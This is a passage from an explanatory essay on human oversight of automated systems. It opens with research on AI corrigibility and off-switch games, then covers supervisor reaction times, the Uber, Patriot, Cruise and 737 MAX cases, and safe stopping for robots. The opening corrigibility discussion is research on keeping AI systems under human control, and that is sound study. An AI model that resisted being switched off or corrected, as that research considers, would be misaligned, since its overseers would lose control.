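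The burden of asking is harder to remove. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate. Such a robot would be safe but practically useless. Once each question carries a penalty, the best robot sometimes acts without asking but still stops if told to. Freedman and Gleave are unsure whether to call this behaviour corrigible, the usual term for machines that let people correct them or switch them off. This behaviour closely resembles revocable autonomy, and the rule for c shows why it can be the best choice when early harm is small.

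*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) splits this penalty into one that applies whenever the machine asks and another that applies if the human then steps in. If the human trusts the machine after a question, asking has brought no benefit. Asking is therefore worthwhile only where the human's corrections are valuable enough to outweigh both penalties, including those for questions that led to no correction. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also treats human attention as limited and studies when to use it, without relying on the machine being unsure what people want.

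That reliance is a weakness of the original game. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the result applies only to a machine that is already trying to do what is best for the human, and that nobody knows how to guarantee this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead ranks deference above the machine's task, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. Obedience then depends less on the machine's beliefs, but the human's mistakes take full effect. With the numbers used earlier and a human who errs 40% of the time, a machine that always defers achieves 3.2, while one that never asks achieves 4.

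## Whether the supervisor notices and acts in time

The calculation took the supervisor's miss rate as given, but it depends largely on time. The time budget runs from the first sign of a wrong action until the harm. To prevent the harm, a supervisor has to fit all of this into it:

1. The supervisor notices that something is wrong.
2. The supervisor understands what the machine is doing.
3. The supervisor decides whether to cancel.
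4. The supervisor gives the command, for example by pressing a brake pedal.
5. The command reaches the machine.
6. The machine stops or otherwise ends the action.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry that its sensors have missed. If the supervisor presses the brake 2.7 seconds after the first sign of trouble, the car has already covered 81 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 75 metres (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), so the car needs 156 metres to stop.

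If the first sign appears 156 metres before the lorry, the car stops just short of it. If the supervisor takes one second longer to respond, the car hits the lorry at about 19 metres per second (68 km/h). If the supervisor is remote and the command takes half a second to arrive, the car needs 15 metres more to stop than it would with a driver inside. Halving the speed has a larger effect than either delay, reducing the distance needed to 59 metres with the same response time and braking.

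### Responses to an alarm

The 2.7-second figure comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. In nearly all the studies, people sat in a driving simulator while the car drove itself, then had to take control after an alarm or a critical event. The 520 mean take-over times averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

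The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest mean came from an experiment in which the alarm counted down from 60 seconds, so those drivers had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which better shows what causes the differences.

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
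| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| An alarm instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| An alarm with sound instead of a visual one only (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |

An average is a poor basis for a time budget. The standard deviation above measures how much the averages vary between experiments, not how much times vary between drivers. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that individual times are typically skewed to the right, meaning that some drivers take much longer than the average. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded, the clearest misses. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time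 is safe.

It is also unclear how well simulator times apply to real roads. Liang and colleagues conclude that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. They describe 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, in which the average time ranged from 0.83 seconds for one manufacturer to 3.10 seconds for another.

Even a driver who responds in time can respond badly. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) had people read a text on a side screen for about six minutes while a simulated car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. The vehicle in front then moved over, revealing a stationary one, and an alarm sounded eight seconds before the drivers would reach it. Two faster cars were coming up in the lane they might move into.

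Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 crashed, mostly into the first of the faster cars. Most of those who succeeded stopped or slowed down a lot and let both cars pass. The successful drivers also remembered the surrounding traffic better. Eight seconds is about three times the average takeover time, so it seems many of those who crashed had time to act but hadn't understood the situation. The researchers chose this scenario because it had split an earlier group roughly in half, so the 44% crash rate is a poor guide to how often drivers would crash on real roads.

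*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator study of 24 drivers who had slept little the night before. The drivers napped while the car drove itself, until a takeover request woke them. They had 30 seconds to respond. They responded more slowly after light sleep and made more driving errors after deeper sleep.

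A sleepy supervisor may also cancel something that was going well. Tomzig and colleagues mention an Air Canada flight in 2011 on which the first officer returned to duty less than a minute after waking from a nap. The autopilot was holding a safe height, but he wrongly believed an oncoming aircraft was about to hit them and pushed the control column forward. The sudden descent injured passengers.

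### Cancelling without an alarm

The power to revoke matters most when the car hasn't detected its own mistake, so revocations usually have to begin without an alarm. That probably makes them slower than takeovers that begin with one, except in cases such as when the driver already distrusts the car and has a foot over the brake.

The direct evidence supports this, though it doesn't show how large the difference is. Zhang and colleagues' comparison within experiments implies that takeover times are roughly a fifth shorter when there is an alarm. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alarms with 64.7% shorter takeover times. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* lists silent failures, in which the automation fails without warning, among the factors that significantly influence takeover time.

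In a simple average across all conditions in Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers without an alarm look slightly faster than drivers with one, at 2.40 seconds compared with 2.75. But only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without an alarm, and those conditions may have differed in other ways, such as urgency. The participants also had an obvious event to respond to, whereas a car drifting slowly towards a motorcycle may give the supervisor much less to notice.

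Sometimes the alarm comes too late to help the supervisor. In the real-car tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars reached the limits of their steering systems and left their lanes. One warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds beforehand, and the other 0.47 seconds. Few drivers could respond that quickly, so most would have had to notice the problem themselves.

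Takeovers on ordinary roads resemble revocations more closely, because drivers often begin them without a request. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. They examined 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another vehicle, and left out planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights.

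In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of the cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. For takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. The typical conflict took about two seconds to end.

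The drivers didn't necessarily make things worse, since braking takes time to build up and the vehicle ahead may be slowing too. But a time budget that ends when the driver touches the pedal is too short.

Wang and Zhou also reviewed 323 takeovers in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of them, the vehicle visible on video was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or didn't match them. The recordings can't show whether the car's own system had made the same mistake, which would have prevented it from warning the driver.

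The recordings contain only cases in which the driver intervened, so they can't be used to calculate how often drivers missed a problem. They also don't show how long drivers took to notice a problem, because they don't record when the driver could first have seen it. Some recordings came from volunteers who use openpilot, driver-assistance software that enthusiasts install in their own cars, and these drivers may watch the system more closely than most people do.

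### Drone operators and collision alerts

Giving the command, the fourth item in the time budget, can take longer than all the thinking before it. In *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, Kenny and Fern tested this at NASA with six licensed pilots. Each pilot flew a simulated drone through busy airspace near Los Angeles on four 45-minute missions, using a different set of controls each time. The drone's collision avoidance system issued instructions to climb or descend. The standard for crewed aircraft is to respond to such instructions within five seconds.

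| Controls | How the drone changed height | Average response | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The operator selected the next point on the route and typed in a new height | 10.75 seconds | 74% |
| Knobs | The operator entered a new height in a quick control panel | 12.20 seconds | 64% |
| Management by exception | The computer proposed the change, and the operator accepted or rejected it | 3.45 seconds | 90% |
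| Fully automated | The computer made the change and informed the operator | Not measured | Not measured |

The alert was of the same kind in every mission, so the large differences probably came from the controls. Operators complained that editing the route took too long, and some started editing before the alert because they expected it. The panel meant to be quick was no faster than the manual method. An operator who has to go through several menus to cancel could therefore run out of time, even when there would have been plenty of time to press a single button.

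The result for management by exception somewhat overstates the operators' performance. If they did nothing for five seconds, the computer made the change anyway, which capped response times and meant that some indecision counted as a correct response. This design was therefore notify-first, with an extra button for agreeing early. The fully automated design was closer to a revocable one, but Kenny and Fern didn't measure how quickly operators could have cancelled a wrong change, because every automatic change followed the alert correctly.

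Kenny and Fern argue that the operator should remain able to override the automation, saying that workload scores were lower under management by exception than under full automation. Their figures don't clearly show this. The physical workload score was slightly lower, but the time pressure score was higher, and neither difference was significant. The experiment didn't test the better reasons for an override. Kenny and Fern also note that a satellite link can delay the drone's response by up to two seconds, which would take up to 40% of a five-second window.

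### The double bind of early and late intervention

A supervisor who has noticed something odd still has to decide whether it is bad enough to cancel. In their air traffic study, Dekker and Woods brought together four working controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot. They taught the group the proposed rules for letting aircraft choose their own routes, and gave them incidents to resolve on a radar picture. The researchers set no time limit because they wanted the group to consider as many possibilities as they could.

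In the main incident, an aircraft lost its radio just after reporting that it was starting to climb. Its altitude reporting failed too, so nobody knew how high it was, and the group disagreed about where its pilots would go. Meanwhile, a wave of rush-hour traffic was approaching its path. The participants considered these responses:

- **Take control of every approaching aircraft.** This would have kept them well apart, but the others objected that a controller suddenly responsible for all of them would face "a mad scramble".
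- **Ask every pilot to announce manoeuvres in advance.** A busy controller couldn't have listened to all the messages.
- **Take control of only the aircraft at the front.** The ones behind would still have chosen their own paths, and mixing the two groups might have made a collision more likely.
- **Warn the approaching pilots.** Nobody could say what the silent aircraft would do, so the warning would have told them little.

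The group never agreed on a response. One controller eventually asked whether they had to do anything, and another suggested that the approaching pilots could see the aircraft better on their own displays.

Dekker and Woods found the same pattern in incidents involving turbulence, thunderstorms and loss of cabin pressure, and call it a double bind. A controller who intervenes early doesn't yet know which aircraft will be affected, so has to restrict many of them on little evidence. This is hard to justify and delays traffic, and pilots may resist it. A controller who waits knows more, but by then may have time to instruct only a few aircraft and has to control them in detail.

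As the car approaches the lorry, the supervisor can have little time between intervening too early and too late. If the car normally brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 150 metres to stop, so even if it has detected the lorry, it can wait until it is 150 metres away before braking. A supervisor who waits until then to see whether it brakes, and then takes 2.7 seconds to respond, needs 156 metres to stop and hits the lorry at about 30 km/h. A supervisor who brakes earlier may be cancelling a correct action. An alert supervisor who can respond in one second needs only 105 metres, which leaves 1.5 seconds to decide.

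According to Dekker and Woods, an alarm doesn't remove the problem of deciding when to intervene, because somebody has to choose the threshold at which it sounds. With a low threshold, it interrupts people about situations that would have resolved themselves, and with a high one, it alerts them only when the situation is already deteriorating. Dekker and Woods also doubt that training or experience can remove the problem. After intervening almost too late, controllers may start to intervene early, but then they can't tell whether they needed to, and they may gradually go back to waiting.

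The study involved one small group, a static display and rules that no one had used in practice, so it can't show how often real controllers would intervene too late. The dilemma is still convincing because it doesn't depend on those details. Dekker and Woods also describe a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors often let faults get worse because they didn't know how their intervention would interact with the automatic correction.

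One proposed solution is for the machine to show continuously how much effort it needs to stay in control, and why, instead of giving no signal until it reaches its limit. The car's display, for example, could mark the lorry as soon as the car detects it. A supervisor who sees an unmarked lorry 300 metres ahead has good reason to intervene and several seconds to do it.

### Vigilance and lost practice

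People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed signs of submarines. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small jumps and to press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about one in six double jumps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, applied such findings to industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers often automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask those same people to check that the automation is working. An alarm can help them monitor it, but someone then has to notice if the alarm fails.

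Bainbridge also argued that designers automate what they know how to automate, which leaves people with the tasks that were too difficult or unusual. These tasks require more skill than the routine ones, but operators lose their skills because the machine does all the routine work. When a tyre bursts, someone who has watched a car drive itself for a year may have almost no recent practice, while someone who has driven manually every day has thousands of hours. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

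The supervisor will probably miss a larger share of errors if errors become rare, but the earlier calculation treated the machine's error rate and the supervisor's miss rate as independent. With 1% of actions bad and 30% of those missed, the override was worth having only if the supervisor cancelled less than about 1.3% of good actions. If boredom raises the miss rate to 80%, that limit falls to about 0.4%, so the same override can lose most of its value.

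### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel and could have braked or steered at any time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
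|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
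| 0.2 | The car began to slow gradually and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her previous movement, so it didn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't provided for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing.

Uber had added the one-second suppression to avoid hard braking for false alarms. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard, or the operator was supposed to take over. But the car didn't alert the operator that it had detected an emergency and was delaying braking. If a collision was still unavoidable after the second, the car was designed only to slow gradually and give an alert. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it and Uber's system wouldn't interfere with each other.

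The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the trip and looked back at the road about one second before the impact. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so hard braking had to begin at least 1.6 seconds before the impact for it to stop short of Herzberg. Even an alert at 1.2 seconds would have come too late for the car to stop in time, though braking then could have slowed it before it hit her.

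If the operator had begun to respond when the radar first detected Herzberg and had taken the average 2.7 seconds, the car could have stopped with more than a second to spare. In the dark, she might have seen Herzberg later than the radar did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing one. The car depended on a person to intervene in an emergency, but monitoring it was a long and monotonous task. Uber had previously put two people in each test car but had reduced this to one some months earlier. A camera recorded the operator, but the company rarely checked the recordings, so it had little idea whether she was watching the road.

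### The Patriot shootings in Iraq

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 had far more time. Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically or after an operator approves. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the crew's display showed it as a missile heading straight for them. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

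According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. They sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

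The crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. Kahn and colleagues describe a similar problem throughout the Patriot force. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training emphasised "rote drills", and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. They quote an assessment that operators had become biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

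On 2 April, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootings, later wrote that crews had kept their launchers on standby after the first shooting. When the supposed missile appeared, a commander ordered the launchers made ready, but the battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired immediately. The crew could prevent a launch by keeping the launchers on standby, but they seem not to have realised that taking them off standby would let the battery fire.

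The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that the system's displays, software and operating procedures didn't suit the war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq launched only nine ballistic missiles at targets that Patriot defended. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misidentification would produce some false targets. A crew that trusted every warning would respond quickly to the missiles but could also fire on friendly aircraft.

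The crew had a minute, more than 20 times the average driver's takeover time, but it didn't help them much when nearly everything they could see supported the machine's mistake. More time would have helped only if they had used it to question the display. But training people to distrust the machine is also risky. The crew of the Vincennes disregarded a correct identification by Aegis.

### Remedies and the miss rate

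Alarms are the most researched remedy, but they can't help with mistakes the machine doesn't detect. Faster responses aren't always better, either. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* also found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering and moderately more crashes. Urgent situations probably explain part of this, since they make drivers hurry and are more dangerous to begin with.

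Giving people more time seems more promising than making them hurry. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors, and UN rules already require some automated cars to allow about ten seconds for a takeover. But Liang and colleagues found that outcomes get worse again if the takeover request comes unnecessarily early, partly because drivers may take it for a false alarm. Designers can also lower the car's speed, which gives the supervisor more time even when the car doesn't detect its mistake and so gives no alarm.

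Driver monitoring addresses the problem in Tempe, where the supervisor wasn't looking. It should reduce long lapses of attention, but there is less evidence that it helps supervisors catch the machine's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues report that US regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a role. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent warnings and suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The regulators opened a new investigation four months later, and Kahn and colleagues said it was unclear whether the changes had worked.

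Drivers can also adapt to the monitoring. In a small 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, people using Autopilot learned to respond to the reminders before they escalated, but kept doing other things between them. This is better than never looking up, but it still leaves gaps in attention of several seconds, and in the lorry example the collision comes little more than five seconds after the first sign.

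With practice, people take over about a second faster in their second takeover in an experiment than in their first, and a car on a motorway travels about 30 metres in that time. But the participants usually repeated the task within the same session or soon afterwards, so this doesn't show that they would still be faster after a year without an emergency. Schnebelen and colleagues describe an experiment that compared written instructions, tutorials and practical training. Practical training made drivers take control sooner, but it didn't improve how they looked at the road. Schnebelen and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which drivers with previous training performed better, so training may improve more than speed.

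Good supervisors are hard to identify in advance. Schnebelen and colleagues gave participants nine tests of attention, memory and related abilities, and combined the results with age and driving experience. Their best model correctly predicted whether a driver would crash in about 71% of cases, compared with 56% for predicting that no one would crash. The improvement is useful for research, but an employer who used the model to choose supervisors would reject many capable people and accept many who would crash.

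Most of these studies measure how fast people respond to an alarm, but the miss rate also depends on whether they notice mistakes that trigger no alarm. Airport security offers a way to test this. Software adds images of weapons to some X-ray scans of real bags, and the screeners have to find them. The employer learns how many they miss, and the screeners see threats often enough to keep looking for them.

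A company that supervises drones or robotaxis could do the same with simulated faults on the supervisor's screen, as long as the resulting commands didn't reach a real vehicle. The method is harder to use with someone in a moving car, because a staged mistake could be as dangerous as a real one. Simulators are the obvious alternative, provided the faults come without warning and only after the supervisor has had time to get bored.

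## Whether the command stops the machine and leaves it safe

Revocable autonomy also depends on what the machine does after it receives the cancel command. Even when a supervisor cancels in time, the machine may stop somewhere dangerous, fall over, or start the same action again a few seconds later.

### Pausing, cancelling and undoing

Suppose a warehouse robot is stacking boxes on the wrong shelf. If its supervisor pauses it, the arm holds still with a box in its gripper and can carry on later. If the supervisor cancels the rest of the task, the robot puts that box down and leaves the others on the wrong shelf. If the supervisor tells it to undo its work, it takes them all down.

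Many physical actions allow only pausing and cancelling, because the machine can't reverse what it has already done.

| Action | Pause | Cancel the remainder | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot stacks boxes | The arm holds still | The robot stops stacking and leaves the boxes where they are | The robot takes the boxes down |
| A drone sprays weedkiller on a field | The drone hovers with its sprayer off | The drone flies home | Not possible |
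| A robot drills a hole in a steel plate | The drill stops in the hole | The drill withdraws and leaves a shallow hole | Not possible |

Some actions can't be paused. An airliner about to land can climb away, but it can't hover above the runway. Undoing an action is also a new action with its own risks, since a robot taking boxes down can drop one. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson suggest that giving AI systems bodies may make it much harder to undo their actions or shut them off.

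Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. A robot that stops while lifting an engine leaves it hanging over the workbench. He wants engineers to approve a way to exit each action in advance, then test the robot by withdrawing its permission at random points. Random timing is a good idea because someone running a demonstration can easily stop the robot at a convenient moment.

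He also distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. A supervisor may decide to end a job while the robot is working properly and endangering nobody. The robot can then finish lowering the engine, whereas a person in its path would be a reason to stop at once.

### Stop categories for industrial machines

Safety standards for industrial machines define three ways of stopping.

| Stop category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards |
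|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power at once | Off |
| 1 | It comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | Off |
| 2 | It comes to a controlled stop | On |

Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, calls category 0, which cuts the power, an uncontrolled stop. It works even if the machine's software has failed. But a heavy saw blade may spin for a long time without power, so a category 1 stop, which uses the motor to slow the blade, can be safer. JVL's *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050*, a motor manual quoting the electrical standard, describes category 2 as leaving power available to the machine. This suits a robot arm that has to hold its position and restart quickly, but a software fault could make the arm move.

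According to JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, not category 2, and must override every other function in every mode. A pause button that leaves the motors powered can be useful, but it can't serve as the emergency stop.

Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains that an emergency stop is only a complementary measure, because it doesn't prevent people from being exposed to the danger. The main protection has to come from something else, such as a fence or a sensor that stops the machine automatically. Factory standards therefore rely less on a person pressing a button than many revocable designs do.

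### The protective distance

Many factories protect people with a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when someone breaks one. The curtain has to be far enough away that the machine stops before the person can reach it. The standard for this distance, ISO 13855, used to give the formula S = K × T + C. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the current version, which took effect in November 2024:

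S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

- S is the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger.
- K is the person's approach speed, 1,600 mm per second for walking or 2,000 for a reaching hand.
- T is the time from the moment the sensor detects the person until the machine is safe.
- D<sub>DS</sub> replaces C and allows for how far someone can reach past the curtain before it reacts.
- Z is an extra allowance for problems such as measurement errors and worn brakes.

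If a machine takes half a second to stop and the two allowances add up to 200 mm, the safe distance for a person walking towards it at 1,600 mm per second is 1,600 × 0.5 + 200 = 1,000 mm, or one metre. Relying on a supervisor who takes two seconds to notice the person and press a button would add 3.2 metres, and few factories could spare that much space around every machine.

The 2024 edition also covers machines that move towards the person. A robot approaching at half a metre per second could travel up to 25 cm during the half-second, so the curtain would have to be that much further away.

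ISO's *Safety of machinery — Positioning of safeguards* (2024) doesn't consider people who run, jump or fall towards the machine, and it excludes the risks of "gravity falls". Its formula works best for a machine that stays in place once it stops.

### Balancing robots

A walking robot may fall when it loses power. Some humanoids weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kg), enough to crush a person, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the fail-passive gap, because ordinary safety standards assume that a machine without power is harmless.

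Researchers at Siemens put a small humanoid in a work area measuring 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side. Breaking the curtain or pressing the emergency stop sends the robot a wireless command to stand still and keep its balance. The electronics respond quickly, but the robot needs 0.3 to 1 second to stop. If it has one foot in the air, it has to put that foot down first. Stopping too sharply can also make it fall.

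Ding and colleagues give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds. At walking speed, that requires 1.76 metres before any allowances, which is more than the shorter side of the work area. Their total also seems too low, because it allows only 39 milliseconds for the wireless message, while the system waits up to 192 milliseconds before treating the link as lost. With the longer time, the total is about 1.27 seconds and the required distance is about two metres.

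The robot's stop has been tentatively compared to category 1, but category 1 ends with the power off, and this robot needs power to keep standing. Category 2, which leaves the power on, seems a better match while the robot is standing, but an emergency stop can't be category 2. The robot's makers therefore can't satisfy the usual rule for emergency stops just by making the balanced stop more reliable.

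Reliability is also a problem, because the balancing software has no calculated rate of dangerous failures. In a conventional emergency stop that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, the two switches that cut the power have a calculated rate of about one dangerous failure in 700 million hours.

One approach is to predict whether a stop will succeed. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, simulate stops at many moments in a robot's task and record whether the robot reaches a stable stance without falling, hitting anything forbidden or overextending a joint. They use the results to train a monitor that estimates the probability of a safe stop. If the probability drops below a threshold, the monitor stops the robot while a safe stop is still likely. A higher threshold prevents more falls but also interrupts more work unnecessarily.

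Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* that trying to stay upright can be worse than a controlled fall. Their system attempts a standing stop only if two separate estimates both indicate that it should work. Otherwise, it switches the joints to a damped mode, which resists movement but doesn't keep the robot standing.

In simulations that began from 179,650 poses taken from recordings of human movement, the standing stop succeeded 96.4% of the time. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second. The system's approvals were correct 99.78% of the time, and it wrongly approved 3.89% of the stops that would have failed. If these figures describe the same simulations, they imply that it approved only about two-thirds of the stops that would have succeeded. The robot would then often go down when it could have stayed standing,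 which may be acceptable in an empty work area but not next to a person.

Manufacturers use simpler solutions. According to Mint, Neura Robotics designs its humanoid to collapse onto itself if it can't regain its balance, and Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robots on heavy wheeled bases. Agility's humanoids work inside a plexiglass cage at a car-parts factory. The cage is the most convincing of these protections because it works even if the robot loses its balance.

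### Standards for balancing robots

No finished ISO safety standard covers industrial robots that have to balance. According to the original proposal for one, published by BSI (the British standards body), the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, the standards for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply to industrial settings.

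The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is a committee draft, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as under consultation. The draft covers robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid in a home or a restaurant.

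ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that ISO approved the project to write a safety standard for humanoids in May 2025, and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. They hope to publish the standard in about May 2028. Robot Today, a robotics website, says China already has a national standard for humanoids, but describes it as certifying the robot's intelligence, which is different from showing that the robot can stop without falling.

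### Aircraft, ships and cars

An airliner cannot stop in the air. If its pilots cancel the planned route, they still have to fly somewhere and land, which can take hours if the plane is over an ocean. A drone with several rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs low.

*Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), a University of York blog post by the safety engineer John McDermid, uses the term "minimum risk state" for the condition such a machine has to reach. A car may need only tens of seconds to pull over, but a ship might need several days to reach port, or it could stay where it is and wait for a crew to fetch it. The longer the journey to safety, the more of the machine has to keep working after something has gone wrong.

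A car can stop almost anywhere, but if it stops in the fast lane of a motorway, it becomes an obstacle for everyone behind it. Pulling over is often safer, but the car must steer and detect what is around it. If it is stopping because of a sensor fault or a crash, it may not be able to do either well.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit her too, then stopped with her underneath.

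The taxi's software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. It was programmed to pull out of traffic after this type of collision, so the taxi drove forward again. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (six metres), reaching around 7 miles per hour, and severely injured her. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to collisions.

The taxi was already in a safer state when it stopped after the collision than the one it then tried to reach by pulling over. A rule to stay put after every collision would have prevented the dragging, but it would also leave cars blocking traffic after minor scrapes. A better rule would let the car move only if it can establish that nobody is underneath or in front of it, and otherwise require it to ask a person first. This would make the car approval-first after a crash, even if it is fully autonomous the rest of the time. Letting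 remote staff cancel the pull-over would have been much less useful, because the dragging lasted only a few seconds.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an automatic system called MCAS repeated its action after the pilots had cancelled it. Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

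With a faulty sensor, the sequence was:

1. The sensor indicated that the nose was too high when it wasn't.
2. MCAS moved the tail for up to about ten seconds, pushing the nose down.
3. A pilot pressed the thumb switches on the control column, which stopped MCAS and moved the tail back.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again.

On earlier 737s, pilots could also stop automatic nose-down movements of the tail by pulling back on the control column. Boeing disabled this for MCAS, which was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back. The pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times on 29 October 2018 before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. They could cancel each action, but to stop MCAS from acting again they would have had to use two cut-out switches between their seats.

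The evening before, pilots had saved the same aircraft by using the cut-out switches to disconnect the electric motor that moved the tail. But this also disabled their thumb switches, so they had to move the tail by turning a wheel by hand. Earlier 737s had a separate switch that disconnected only the automatic commands. On the MAX, pilots couldn't turn off the automation without losing their own electric control.

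On 10 March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the cut-out switches. By then the tail was far out of position and the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand. They seem to have switched the motor back on to move the tail, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing expected pilots to treat any fault as a runaway stabiliser, an existing emergency in which the tail keeps moving by itself. But MCAS stopped and started, which made the fault harder to recognise. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use the cut-out switches, and Boeing described MCAS to airlines a few days later. In the instructions, using the thumb switches to relieve the force on the controls before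 cutting the power was optional, though it could determine whether pilots could turn the wheel afterwards.

Boeing's redesign limits MCAS to one activation each time the sensors indicate that the nose is too high. Factory machines follow a stricter rule. In Ding and colleagues' work area, the robot can't move again after a stop until an operator clears the cause and confirms the restart. An aircraft can't always wait for a confirmation, but there is good reason for a system to stay off after a pilot has overruled it several times in a minute.

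### When the link fails

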